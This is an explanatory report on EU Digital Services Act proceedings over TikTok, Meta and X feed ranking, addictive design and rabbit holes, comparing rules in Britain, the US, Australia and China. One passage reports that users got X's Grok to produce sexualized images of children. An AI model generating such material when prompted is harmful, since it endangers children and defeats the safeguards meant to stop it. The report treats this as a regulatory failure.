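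Investigators obtained internal documents and studied about 20,000 videos, with advice from experts in mental health and the design of such systems. They deliberately chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, including videos from the "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok" trends. One such video may do no harm, but officials argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable person's wellbeing.

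TikTok's "dispersion" software tries to avoid showing too many similar videos on sensitive themes, and users can refresh the feed or press "not interested". The Commission thinks that dispersion doesn't work well enough, that refreshing helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while. One reason is that the ranking prioritizes viewing time over a user's request to see less of something, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

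The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make the controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. Chan (2026) reports in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". TikTok said it already gave people direct control over what they see.

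The Commission's statements about viewing time fit the audit by Jamie and colleagues, in which accounts that lingered on mental health videos got far more of them than accounts that skipped them. But the audit also suggests skipping works fairly well, at least for a new account. The Commission has not published figures on how often real users end up in these sequences, and it keeps its test methods secret so platforms can't game them. TikTok can challenge the evidence in the case file, but outsiders can't yet judge how strong it is.

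Removing viewing time from the ranking would probably solve only part of the problem. TikTok would stop showing more sad videos to somebody who watches them without pressing a button. But a teenager who likes every weight-loss video would still get more of them, unless TikTok also stopped treating likes as requests for more. Comments and shares would also count for more in the ranking, which could favour posts that start arguments.

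TikTok may have much better evidence on whether dispersion works. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described by Martin, TikTok had a control group of about 10% of its users, from whom it withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Chase Nasca, a member of that group, died by suicide in February 2022, aged 16. He had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide. US senators demanded answers from the company in August 2026.

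A control group is a good way to test whether a safeguard works, and a comparison that large could detect even a small effect. But TikTok could have left minors out of the control group, or run the comparison only briefly before giving everyone the safeguard. His death alone also can't show what the changes would have done for him. The results for the whole group would be more informative, and publishing them would help settle whether the Commission is right to call dispersion ineffective.

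### Instagram, Facebook and X

On 10 July 2026 the Commission made similar findings about Instagram and Facebook. The law firm Slaughter and May reports that the Commission believed Meta had disregarded information about minors' night-time use and about how reels and stories could lead to excessive use. Teenagers could easily dismiss time limits, even those Meta had switched on by default. The Commission suggested turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, adding effective breaks and making the ranking "less engagement-oriented".

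Turning a feature off by default is a milder remedy than banning it. People who find autoplay convenient can turn it back on, and the share of users who do would be some evidence of whether people wanted it.

The proceedings against X began in December 2023. In January 2026 the Commission extended them to cover all the systemic risks of X's ranking, including the effects of its switch to a system based on Grok, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). X later published much of that system's code and its weights. The release shows outsiders how X scores posts, but Article 34 requires X to assess how that scoring affects people.

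| Service | Subject | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, February 2026 |
| TikTok | Protection of minors' accounts | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
| TikTok | Rabbit holes | Preliminary findings, November 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Access by children under 13 | Preliminary findings, April 2026 |
| Instagram and Facebook | Addictive design | Preliminary findings, July 2026 |
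| Instagram and Facebook | Rabbit holes | Still under investigation in July 2026 |
| X | Feed ranking | Investigation extended, January 2026 |
| X | Grok's functions within X | Investigation opened, January 2026 |
| X | Blue checks, advertising records and researchers' data access | Decision and €120 million fine, December 2025 |

No case about ranking or addictive design appears to have reached a final decision. The X fine is still relevant because X argued that being forced to change its blue checks would violate its freedom to conduct a business, and the Commission rejected that argument. TikTok and Meta could make a stronger version of it, since infinite scroll and personalized ranking are much more central to their products than blue checks are to X's.

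### What the risk reports and audits contain

Very large platforms must publish their risk assessments and audits, though they can remove confidential information. A typical assessment lists the risks, rates how severe and likely each one is, describes the safeguards, and then rates the risk that remains.

TikTok's 2025 assessment gives one set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks". As Isola describes it, this category covers extended use, repeated exposure to similar videos, social comparison and dangerous challenges. TikTok rates the category as medium-high risk before safeguards and medium afterwards. If dangerous challenges became rarer while repeated exposure to similar videos became more common, the combined rating might not change.

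The assessment is also vague about TikTok's main safeguard. It states that dispersion limits repetition, but not how much repetition TikTok allows. Isola points out that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them. A control used by two million people would score well on this measure even if it barely changed their feeds.

Companies choose their own risk categories, so a risk can easily be left out. In *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, Isola compares the reports from 2023 to 2025. Meta does not list mental wellbeing as a separate risk because it says it considers wellbeing when rating the severity of every other risk. Its reports contain no analysis of how features such as infinite scroll affect wellbeing. TikTok had no category for excessive use in 2023 but added one in 2024, a few months after the Commission opened its investigation. Isola suspects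 that regulatory pressure was partly responsible. However, the safeguards hardly changed the following year.

In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, even though people could use it within X. One of the reports rated child sexual abuse material as a low risk. In late 2025 and early 2026, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of children. Vergnolle argues that the Commission should stop platforms from choosing which of their services to assess.

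An audit could catch some of these weaknesses, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor. The Act tries to protect auditors' independence by barring firms that have recently done related work for the platform. A harder problem is that auditors have no agreed standard to apply. They can check that TikTok's dispersion software does what the company's documents describe, but nobody has set a maximum number of similar videos in a row, so two competent auditors could look at the same feed and disagree about whether the safeguard is effective.

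Companies can also report the same weakness in their annual reports for years. In its findings on scam advertisements, the Commission said that Meta had identified the risk in its first four reports and that the risk had remained largely unchanged.

### The proposed KIDS Act

The Commission wants more specific rules for children. It already has more than 60 pages of guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms to protect minors' privacy, safety and security. The KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, would turn some of this guidance into binding law (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*).

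A European Commission proposal would bar platforms from designing their services in ways likely to encourage excessive use by minors, according to *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (Smalley, 2026). The proposal names autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, and notifications that pull children back to an app. These protections would apply unless the platform had established that a user was over 18. Children could open their own accounts at 15. Those aged 13 and 14 could have only a "mini account" set up by a parent and limited to an hour a day.

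The proposal would also prohibit platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. On a literal reading, a company could comply by giving survey answers a tiny weight and leaving the rest of its formula unchanged. In *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*, members of the European Parliament call for a stricter rule that would ban engagement-based ranking for minors. Both the Parliament and the member states must approve the KIDS Act for it to become law.

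### Britain, the American states, Australia and China

Governments elsewhere have chosen quite different targets:

| Place | Who the main rules protect | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Under-18s | Keep the most harmful material out of children's feeds |
| California | Under-18s | Get a parent's consent before showing a personalized feed |
| Australia | Under-16s | Take reasonable steps to prevent them from having accounts |
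| China | All users, with extra rules for minors | Let users switch off personalized recommendations, and don't induce addiction |

In Britain, Ofcom's codes under the Online Safety Act have applied to children's feeds since July 2025. A platform whose ranking poses a significant risk should filter out pornography and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It should give less prominence to other harmful material, including posts that shame certain body types or promote hopelessness. Children should be able to say what they don't want to see. A company can use other measures if they protect children equally well. Ofcom can fine a company that breaches the Act up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

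The British rules are based on categories of content, so an inspector can look at a child's feed and count the posts that shouldn't be there. They are less suited to a stream of "what I eat in a day" videos, because most of those videos don't encourage an eating disorder. The British government has since announced plans to ban social media for under-16s and, according to Slaughter and May, was also considering overnight curfews and breaks in infinite scrolling for under-18s.

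California's 2024 law on "addictive feeds" bars platforms from showing minors feeds that select posts using data about them, unless a parent consents. Platforms can still show posts from accounts the minor has chosen to follow. New York passed a similar law the same year. Both laws could change TikTok much more than they change a service built around friends, because most of what TikTok shows comes from strangers. A chronological feed isn't always safer. In the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments, it showed people more posts from untrustworthy sources.

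NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged the California law under the First Amendment. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit let most of the law stand but blocked a requirement to hide the number of likes from minors by default. The judges reasoned that whether a personalized feed expresses a platform's own views depends on how each algorithm works, so a trade group couldn't settle the matter for all its members at once. The ruling left individual companies free to bring their own challenges, so whether such feeds count as speech is still undecided.

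States can also get changes through settlements, which avoid a ruling on that question. According to Martin, European officials told reporters that TikTok's recent settlement with Alabama addressed the app's ranking in less depth than their own case.

Australia's minimum age is meant to keep children off ranked feeds, but it doesn't regulate the ranking itself. Companies face fines of up to A$49.5 million if they don't take reasonable steps to enforce it. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these accounts were probably spare or unused. The eSafety Commissioner's survey, about three months into the ban, found that most children who had accounts had kept them. Children who stay by giving a false age may also lose protections that the platform reserves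 for teenagers. A ban therefore doesn't remove the need for rules about what the feed shows.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Companies must tell users the basic principles of their ranking, give them an easy way to switch off personalized recommendations, and let them delete the labels the system uses to describe them. Companies must not use algorithms that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. Services that could influence public opinion must also register their algorithms with the government and submit a self-assessment. In late 2024 the Cyberspace Administration began a campaign against "information cocoons", its term for feeds that keep showing people very similar material.

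Much of this resembles European law, and China's right to switch off personalization took effect before Article 38 did. But the Chinese rules also require companies to promote "mainstream values" and "positive energy". A government that can order platforms to show fewer distressing posts can use the same power to hide complaints about itself. The maximum fine under the rules is only 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), though Chinese authorities can also pressure companies in other ways.

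### Can a regulator define "addictive"?

Rules on design can address problems that content removal misses. Moderators who judge videos one at a time would approve every item in a stream of legal weight-loss videos, even if the stream as a whole made someone ill. Design rules can also deal with features that users find hard to resist on their own. The consumer organisation BEUC made this case in *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA* (2026), arguing that screen-time tools and parental controls had not effectively reduced harm.

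Slaughter and May objects that the DSA neither defines nor explicitly prohibits addictive design, and that the Commission is using a vague law to make companies redesign their products. The firm warns that this could hurt advertisers, creators and small businesses that use the platforms to find customers. The legal objection is weaker than it sounds because the DSA's introductory text, as Isola notes, explicitly mentions interface design that may stimulate "behavioural addictions", and Article 34 covers serious harm to mental wellbeing whatever the cause is called.

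The lack of an agreed measure is a more serious problem. Suppose TikTok turned off autoplay and average use fell from 90 minutes a day to 75. The Commission might see the lost 15 minutes as compulsive use, while TikTok might see them as time people enjoyed. Total time can't show which is right, just as the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example can't tell from an empty bowl whether guests enjoyed the snacks or couldn't stop eating them. Minors' night-time use and failed attempts to stop are better measures, but the Commission hasn't said what level of either would be acceptable, so a company can't know when it has done enough and a regulator can keep asking for more.

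A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. For instance, a regulator could require that after a user presses "not interested" on several dieting videos, such videos make up no more than 5% of the feed for the next month. Regulators could check this with test accounts, and nobody would have to decide whether the user was addicted. Regulators would still have to choose the percentage, and the rule wouldn't help somebody who never presses the button.

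The effect on speech depends on how a rule works. Officials stressed that the TikTok case isn't about removing content, but a demoted video may still lose most of its audience. The mental health videos in the audit by Jamie and colleagues included supportive ones, and a cap on the subject would reduce those too. It would also affect people who post about grief or recovering from an eating disorder. A ban on using viewing time to rank videos would avoid this problem because it treats all subjects alike, but it would change the feeds of millions of people who were never in a rabbit hole.
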